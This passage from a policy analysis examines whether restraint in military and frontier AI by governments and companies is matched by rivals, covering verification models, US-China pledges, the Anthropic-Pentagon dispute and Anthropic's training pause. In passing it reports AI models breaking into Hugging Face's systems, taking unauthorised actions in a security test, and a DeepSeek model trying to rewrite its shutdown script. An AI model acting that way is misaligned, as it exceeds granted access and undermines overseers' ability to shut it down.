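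Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making the loss large enough. First, power may shift so far that the penalty stops mattering. A state that dominated the world would have little to fear from a bad reputation, and chips worth a fortune today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Second, intentions may change, because elections replace leaders and leaders can become more ambitious as their power grows. In the model, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change is greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when that chance is above 10 per cent.

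That threshold assumes the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. If the rival instead saw a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, it would hold off unless it put the chance of American aggression above two-thirds. Patell and Guest conclude that modest measures might be enough in realistic conditions, although none would reassure a rival sure of the worst.

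Drones and targeting software offer a much smaller prize than world domination, so a moderate loss of money or reputation could outweigh it. Sunk costs still fail in the model, however small the prize, because the aggressive state always has more to gain. Changing intentions also remain a problem, since a new president can cancel a predecessor's policy in a day.

Sincere signals can also backfire. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could give Congress more oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, or amend its directive on autonomous weapons. They warn that a rival might take either step as a sign that new weapons were close, and speed up its own work.

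### Why a verified pause may not last

Two rivals might overcome these problems and agree to an inspected pause. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that such an agreement would become harder to sustain as computing power grew. The paper is about frontier models rather than weapons. In its main example, the leader is six months ahead when both sides stop, and each side's computing power keeps doubling every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the later a state starts to cheat, the more computing power it has to cheat with.

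A laggard that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. This is longer than the original six months because most of the laggard's progress had come from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain to be learned as it catches up. If it resumed work after one year of the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader therefore has to discover the cheating and respond.

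Gan assigns a state a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which follows if the other side catches the cheating in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 per cent, or (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0). As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Neither side will pay more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a pause and a race. In the main example, the cost passes this limit in the nineteenth month.

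| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both sides commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The laggard has the leader's computing power and needs none of its ideas | Never begins |

These dates follow from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. Some of the assumptions make the agreement look easier to sustain. On these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed, and many governments would not accept that risk. Gan also counts only the resources that inspection uses, not the danger to security that concerns Coe and Vaynman. Including that danger would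 shorten the agreement or prevent it. However, the model also understates the agreement's prospects by treating being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, even though a leader that restarted on schedule would still finish first in the same simulation.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, and it suggests a long pause needs inspections that improve over time. Growth in computing power matters less for a ban on autonomous attack modes, because the time to respond is short from the first day. If an army could restore such a mode and gain its advantage within a week, Gan's formula would require about 30 times as much monitoring as the two sides would pay for. The stakes in a drone agreement would be different, but a ban that one side could break in a week would still be hard to police.

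### What governments have promised since 2012

The main public commitments on military AI do not provide for inspections, so rivals cannot check whether they are kept. The evidence on whether restraint was believed and matched therefore comes from what each promise required governments to give up and what governments did afterwards.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its two rounds of senior review slow the armed forces somewhat, but the deputy secretary can waive them for urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, though Congress requires it to report any changes. The directive has shaped American programmes more than it has slowed them. Seven months after the revision, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger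 forces.

China has not published a comparable directive. At UN talks in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China was offering to give up very little.

Human control of nuclear weapons is the one subject on which a rival has matched a Western promise, and then only in part. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France undertook to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials later urged China and Russia to do the same. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a sentence that Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence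 Around AI and Stability?*

The Western example may have helped bring this about, but there is no sign that China gave up anything it wanted. The 2024 sentence is also narrower than the Western promise, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning systems that inform it. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false alarm would still count as being in control. There is no public evidence that any country changed its nuclear forces because of these promises.

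The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia have not. It calls for legal reviews, testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The United States had to change little to comply, because the Pentagon already required most of these measures. The first version also included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version, published that November, did not.

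Support from the United States and China has shrunk over successive international summits on military AI. At The Hague in February 2023, both countries endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed non-binding principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, while the United States and China both declined.

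### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have gone further, at least in their stated commitments. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

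Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described it as a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". The narrower version might still allow drones that choose their own targets and the automatic air defences that warships have carried for decades. The broader version would rule out both, which would require militaries to give up more than any other promise on this list.

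China's account does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement, although it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Xi's words also added little to the Chinese government's declaration in September that "AI must be kept under human control".

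Bessent may have described a real understanding that the leaders reached in private, but it is hard to hold China to a promise it has not published. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches at Shenzhen, since Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

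By early December it was too soon to judge whether either army had changed its conduct, but the competition in technology continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

### Cheap talk or groundwork

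Hawks can reasonably object that a government planning to break these promises could have made nearly all of them as easily as one planning to keep them. Washington kept requesting more money for autonomous weapons, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a state can use a shared norm as cover. Rivals may also distrust promises that leave out private companies. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A directive that binds only the Pentagon would do little to reassure those researchers.

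Lonergan agrees that the September arrangements are not arms control, since they include no verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of power. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental war. Such measures can be useful even if neither side trusts the other's intentions, because neither wants a software error to start a war. But they depend on both sides using them, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

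Shared norms can also help establish verification, because inspectors need an agreed definition of what they are looking for. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries promised to announce large military exercises in advance. The promise was not legally binding and gave nobody a right to inspect. Eleven years later, in Stockholm, the same countries agreed to inspections on their own territory that they could not refuse. Negotiators built on the earlier practice, but it was probably Gorbachev's rise to power that made the inspections possible. Shared norms don't always lead to inspections, and the ban on biological weapons has gone without them for more than fifty years.

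The refusals at A Coruña count slightly against the hawkish reading, because the United States and China would have had little reason to decline if signing such texts had no consequences. Perhaps their governments expected the principles to constrain them, in which case a signature would have carried some information. The Trump administration's general dislike of international AI rules could also explain the American refusal.

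Neither the United States nor China is known to have made a real sacrifice in military AI, so the record does not show that rivals would ignore one. Both have promised to avoid things they had little wish to do, and their rivals have responded with similar promises or none. The two governments would provide a more informative test by publishing the same sentence about Shenzhen, with a definition of "major military actions". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

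## When a company refuses military work, does someone else do it?

Companies build nearly all frontier models, so they can hold back on military AI even when their governments do not. The usual objection is that another supplier will do the work instead. If so, a refusal delays the buyer only until a substitute of the same quality is ready. That may take days if several suppliers are equally capable, or years if no other supplier can do the work yet.

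Suppose AI models improve by one point a month, and the best supplier's model is at 20 points while the next best supplier's is at 16. If the best supplier refuses to sell to an army, the army has to wait four months for the second supplier to reach 20 points. It stays four months behind what it could have had for as long as the best supplier keeps that lead.

A refusal also has much less effect if the supplier phases out its model slowly. Suppose the army already uses the 20-point model and needs six months to move its systems to the substitute. If it can keep the old model until then, its capability goes straight from 20 points to 22. If the supplier can cut it off at once, the army has no model for six months.

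### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage, because it had far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software, and most of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. A week later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

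The Pentagon had nine months' notice, and by then many other companies could train software to recognise objects in images. Some of them already worked on Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the project. Anduril, a young weapons maker, won a Maven contract, and Microsoft and Amazon worked on Maven as subcontractors.

Google's contract was reportedly worth $9 million at first. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. The Palantir sums are not directly comparable with Google's because they cover several years and a much larger system. But Maven survived and grew from a tool for labelling drone video into the targeting system that American forces used against Iran.

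Google's departure may still have slowed the project for a time. Leaked company emails suggested managers had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, which implies a larger role than Google ever played. Nobody has estimated how far Maven would have got by 2019 if Google's engineers had kept working on it. The war in Ukraine and language models that did not exist in 2018 contributed a good deal to its later growth.

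The protest probably had some influence on Pentagon policy. In 2018 the Pentagon asked an advisory board of technology executives and academics to draft ethical principles for military AI, which the department adopted in February 2020. Officials wanted to recruit engineers who distrusted them, and the Google dispute had shown that there were many. But this gain was easy to undo. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy deals with responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

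Google's own restraint lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, although hundreds of employees objected. Only the views of its managers and staff had held the company to its pledge, and those views had changed as the market for military AI grew.

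### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted military work within limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

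In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that its model, Claude, was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon replied that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces operate, and that no supplier should have a veto. Pentagon spokesmen said it had no interest in either use. During the talks, though, it reportedly wanted to analyse commercial data on Americans, such as location records, as the law allows.

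On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had just agreed to supply its model Grok for classified work on the same terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

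Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Both gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth formally applied the label in early March, under two laws. In May the Pentagon signed up seven other companies, including Google and OpenAI, for classified work.

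Anthropic sued on 9 March, and because of the two laws the case went to two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to block the Pentagon's other action, according to PBS NewsHour's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). In her full decision on 27 August, Lin found that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers freely, but that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September the Washington court ruled against Anthropic under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

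Contractors spent these months trying to work out what they had to remove. Hegseth's ban originally covered all their business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later narrowed it to their defence contracts. According to internal memos described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the deadline for removing Claude moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. The memo that set the 29 September deadline came a week after Lin's first order and no longer called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but it still required the removal. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, said in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) that most vendors can hardly certify that nothing in their supply chain comes from Anthropic.

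Lin's August decision reversed the wider boycott but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude again. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week later, although the administration was divided over it. The September ruling left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options.

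### How replaceable was Claude?

People who think refusal is futile can point to how quickly Anthropic's rivals signed. xAI signed before the ultimatum, and OpenAI signed on the day it expired. By September, about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who said Maven had moved "months ago". He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had reason to present the move as a success, because he had conducted the negotiations and written the memo that justified the label. The Pentagon has published no comparison of the models.

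Officials were less confident in February and March. One told Axios that Anthropic would need an "orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026), and officials conceded that competitors were behind in specialised government work. Until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon had authorised for classified settings. At the time of the ban, Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*). On the All-In podcast in March, Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one software provider with no alternative (Fortune, 2026). The first removal memo, which CBS News obtained, allowed exemptions for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists". In June the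 Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

The two sets of evidence are consistent if signing a contract is fast but changing an army's habits is slow. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer. Even the best model may add little if the surrounding software is poor. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect a model to their email. Much of that difference seems to come from the Pentagon's own restrictions rather than its choice of supplier.

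The replacement took about seven months, but the armed forces had AI throughout. According to McNamee, Claude remained part of Maven during the campaign against Iran, after the blacklisting. This is the six-month phase-out from the earlier example, in which the buyer keeps the old model until the new one is ready. Anthropic did not try to prevent it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company had no technical way to switch off a model the Pentagon had installed.

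Those seven months are also a poor measure of what the Pentagon lost through Anthropic's refusal, because the Pentagon chose to remove Claude. Anthropic was willing to go on supplying it for everything except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would have lost only those two uses if it had accepted. There is no public evidence that any other company's model has since been used for either, though such work would be classified. The speed with which rivals signed therefore shows that the Pentagon could replace Anthropic as a supplier, but not that anyone has taken up the work Anthropic refused.

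In April 2026, with the Pentagon's ban in force, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos. This later Anthropic model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin cited the reports as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage. The reports also suggest that officials still valued what only Anthropic could offer, and that a buyer's objections to a supplier weaken when no other supplier has an equally good product.

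### The limits that OpenAI published

OpenAI accepted "all lawful" uses but published its own limits on the same subjects. It said that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would run the models in its own cloud with its own safety systems. After protests from users and employees, OpenAI amended the agreement within days. The new version bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and requires a separate contract change before intelligence agencies can use the models, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Pushes Out Anthropic as OpenAI Narrows Its Deal After Backlash*.

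People disagree about how much these limits restrict. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. The clause on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require human approval for every attack, so this clause forbids much less than Anthropic's did. The surveillance clause goes further because it names an activity rather than referring to existing rules.

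Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI's customers and staff get that second clause. They were protesting a deal that OpenAI had announced hours after Anthropic's expulsion, when the two prohibited uses were front-page news. The Pentagon had also just lost its main supplier of classified AI and could not easily do without the next one. OpenAI might have asked for the same terms anyway, but fewer people would probably have read them.

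The dispute may make future refusals less effective. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now keeps several. If one company withdraws its model, Pentagon staff can switch to another they already use. EdgeRunner AI, a smaller firm, had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and signed it within weeks of the blacklisting, according to The American Bazaar. In that case, one company's refusal seems to have sped up the purchase of military AI from another.

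Refusing may also cost a company much more than the contract. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by half or more, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about doing business with it. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin said the damage would have been greater without her order suspending the measures. A company without Anthropic's money, lawyers and commercial customers might reasonably conclude that it could not afford to refuse.

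### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. Five were Western: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. The sixth was Unitree, a Chinese maker of cheap four-legged robots. The companies said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible", and that they did not object to the existing weapons that governments use to defend themselves.

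Armies kept arming such robots after the pledge. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, had displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle a year earlier, and in 2024 the US Army tested one of the company's robots in Saudi Arabia with a gun and AI-assisted aiming. In 2023 US marines fixed an anti-tank rocket launcher to what appeared to be a Go1, a robot that sold for a few thousand dollars and was made by Unitree, which had signed the pledge.

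The Chinese army did much the same. In May 2024 its soldiers exercised in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot that closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the army. That may well be true, because anyone can buy such a robot through a dealer and bolt a weapon to it. China also has state arms makers that never signed any pledge, and one of them supplied the four-legged "robot wolves" in Beijing's military parade in September 2025.

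DJI, a better-known Chinese company and the largest maker of civilian drones, had already run into the same problem. It suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to keep its drones out of the fighting, but both armies kept flying them in large numbers, buying them through other countries. Companies that sell cheap goods to the public have little control over who uses them, whereas an AI company can at least refuse to install its model on a classified network.

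It's hard to tell whether the robot pledge delayed anything. Four-legged robots with guns remain rare in combat, but armies would have reason to prefer flying drones anyway, because they are cheaper and faster. Unusually, a company from the rival country made the same promise. But all six companies already had their own reasons to hold back, as did the rivals that agreed to give up earlier weapons. The companies wanted the public to accept their robots in homes, warehouses and streets, and videos of armed robots were bad for business.

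### What reaches a foreign rival

A refusal can delay a purchase by months. When one of a few suppliers leaves, the others may also be able to charge more or get better terms. The Pentagon has not published prices that would show whether they charge more, but OpenAI's amended contract is some evidence that they can get better terms. The public argument about a refusal may matter more than its effect on prices or terms, because before 2026 few people outside the field had asked whether a private contract or an act of Congress should limit the military's use of AI on Americans.

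None of these effects has been shown to slow another country. Google withdrew from Maven less than a year after China published its national AI plan, and there is no sign that the plan or the Chinese army's interest in AI weakened. One reason may be that rivals pay little attention to which American company serves the Pentagon. The Chinese military researchers in Xiao's study treated Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American power, so they would have had little reason to relax when another part of Google turned down a contract. They could see that the technology existed and that the Pentagon could buy something similar elsewhere.

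A refusal might also spread by example, since engineers in different countries read the same news and sometimes share worries. But the Chinese government has far more power over a company that turned down the army than the US government has over Anthropic, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to take the company's side. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused military work.

Supporters of the Pentagon's position fear the opposite effect, that refusals by American companies will leave the US military behind China's. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this danger is small too. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic, its main AI supplier, during a war and kept using Anthropic's model until the new ones were ready. The switch would have been harder if Anthropic had been years ahead of its competitors, or if all of them had refused together.

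## When one AI company slows down, do the others?

A company can also hold back by building its next model more slowly. Armies use versions of the frontier models that companies sell to everyone else, so slower progress on those models should eventually slow military AI too, unless other developers keep their current pace.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down alone, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

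The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They are well placed to describe the pressure, but the claim that nobody can slow down alone also gives their own companies an excuse not to try. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such knowledge helps companies in a stag hunt, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

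Two companies had stopped some of their training by the end of the summer after accidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after one of its models took unauthorised actions in a British government security test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement.

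The pauses show that competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down. But each company had its own accident to deal with, so we can't conclude that one company's restraint caused another's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei called for a general slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack showed how a more capable group of AI agents might do serious damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

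His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

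Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI also backed the essay (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The head of Google DeepMind had joined them by that evening (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Parekh wrote that the US and Chinese governments both left the matter to the companies.

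The rivals agreed quickly, but agreeing required little of them. The essay did not commit Anthropic to any further slowdown, and a company that would never pause alone can still sincerely want everyone to pause together. Public pressure was also high. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The only specific promise that a rival matched was to admit evaluators, which doesn't slow anyone down but could make a later promise to slow down easier to check.

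### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced two measures that affected Anthropic's pace. The company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay.

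The second measure was an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Forecasters soon estimated how much difference these measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that models the path to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay.

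| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
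| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The pretraining delay has a small effect because other research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during those six weeks, and the run that starts in January will benefit from what they find. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stored-up progress an "algorithmic overhang" and prefers waiting periods for that reason.

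A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, which then arrives later to help develop the next. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. But researchers can keep using the previous model. If that lets them work half as fast as they would with the new one, the delay falls to 42 days, not far from Gould and Bostock's 37.

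All the estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, so Gould and Bostock's figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. For the 60–90-day wait, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The 14-day figures likewise depend on Anthropic continuing its experiment throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. Lifland thought the estimate of 2–3 days for the pretraining delay was slightly too low.

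Even so, the estimates are far below the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace one model with another, so an army would hardly notice a delay of a few days.

The figures also measure only how long the frontier is delayed, not whether rivals slow down in response. The frontier could be delayed by three days whether a rival copies Anthropic's pause, ignores it or uses the time to catch up.

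### What rivals did next

By 5 December no other developer had announced a delayed training run or a waiting period in response to Anthropic's, but five days is too short to conclude much. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley wrote that OpenAI had also slowed by about the same amount during the autumn because of safety problems. If he is right, OpenAI's delay began before Anthropic's announcement and had a different cause.

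Another commenter asked whether Anthropic's pause was real, since the company might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training. A rival deciding whether to pause would want to know this too. A proposal by annawang would partly address the problem for waiting periods. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The fingerprint would identify the version without revealing its weights, but the auditor would still need a way to detect forbidden use.

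Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures that Parekh quoted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but that day's trading gave rivals little evidence that their own shareholders would react badly to a short delay.

The nearest thing to a Chinese response was a risk policy published on 3 December by DeepSeek, which lets anyone download the weights of its models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will test each new model without its safety filters before releasing the weights, and will hold its most capable models to stricter conditions. The policy restricts the release of models but does not delay their training.

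It probably wasn't a reply to Amodei either. A 12-page policy that sets up three tiers of risk and an approval process is unlikely to have taken three days to write. About a week earlier the research group Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model, tested without the provider's filters, tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials. Xi Jinping had also called for both openness and "security and controllability" in July, before either of Amodei's essays, as Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

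Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, has explained why he would not hold back. He writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. In a blog post on 13 September, he wrote that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career. He concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

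Liu is almost certainly right about himself, because his colleagues at DeepSeek would do the work if he stopped. The same reasoning is weaker for a leading company, because companies that learn from its models would lose a source of ideas if it stopped.

He also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI, which gave him a reason to continue even if Anthropic paused. He compared Anthropic having permanent control of such AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Someone who believes that would see an American pause as a chance to catch up. Zhang reports that most online comments supported him and that several prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government has endorsed his view, so it is evidence of the mood among Chinese engineers rather than of policy.

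### How a pause could slow the followers

A follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. It can read what the leader publishes, see which products work, and use distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

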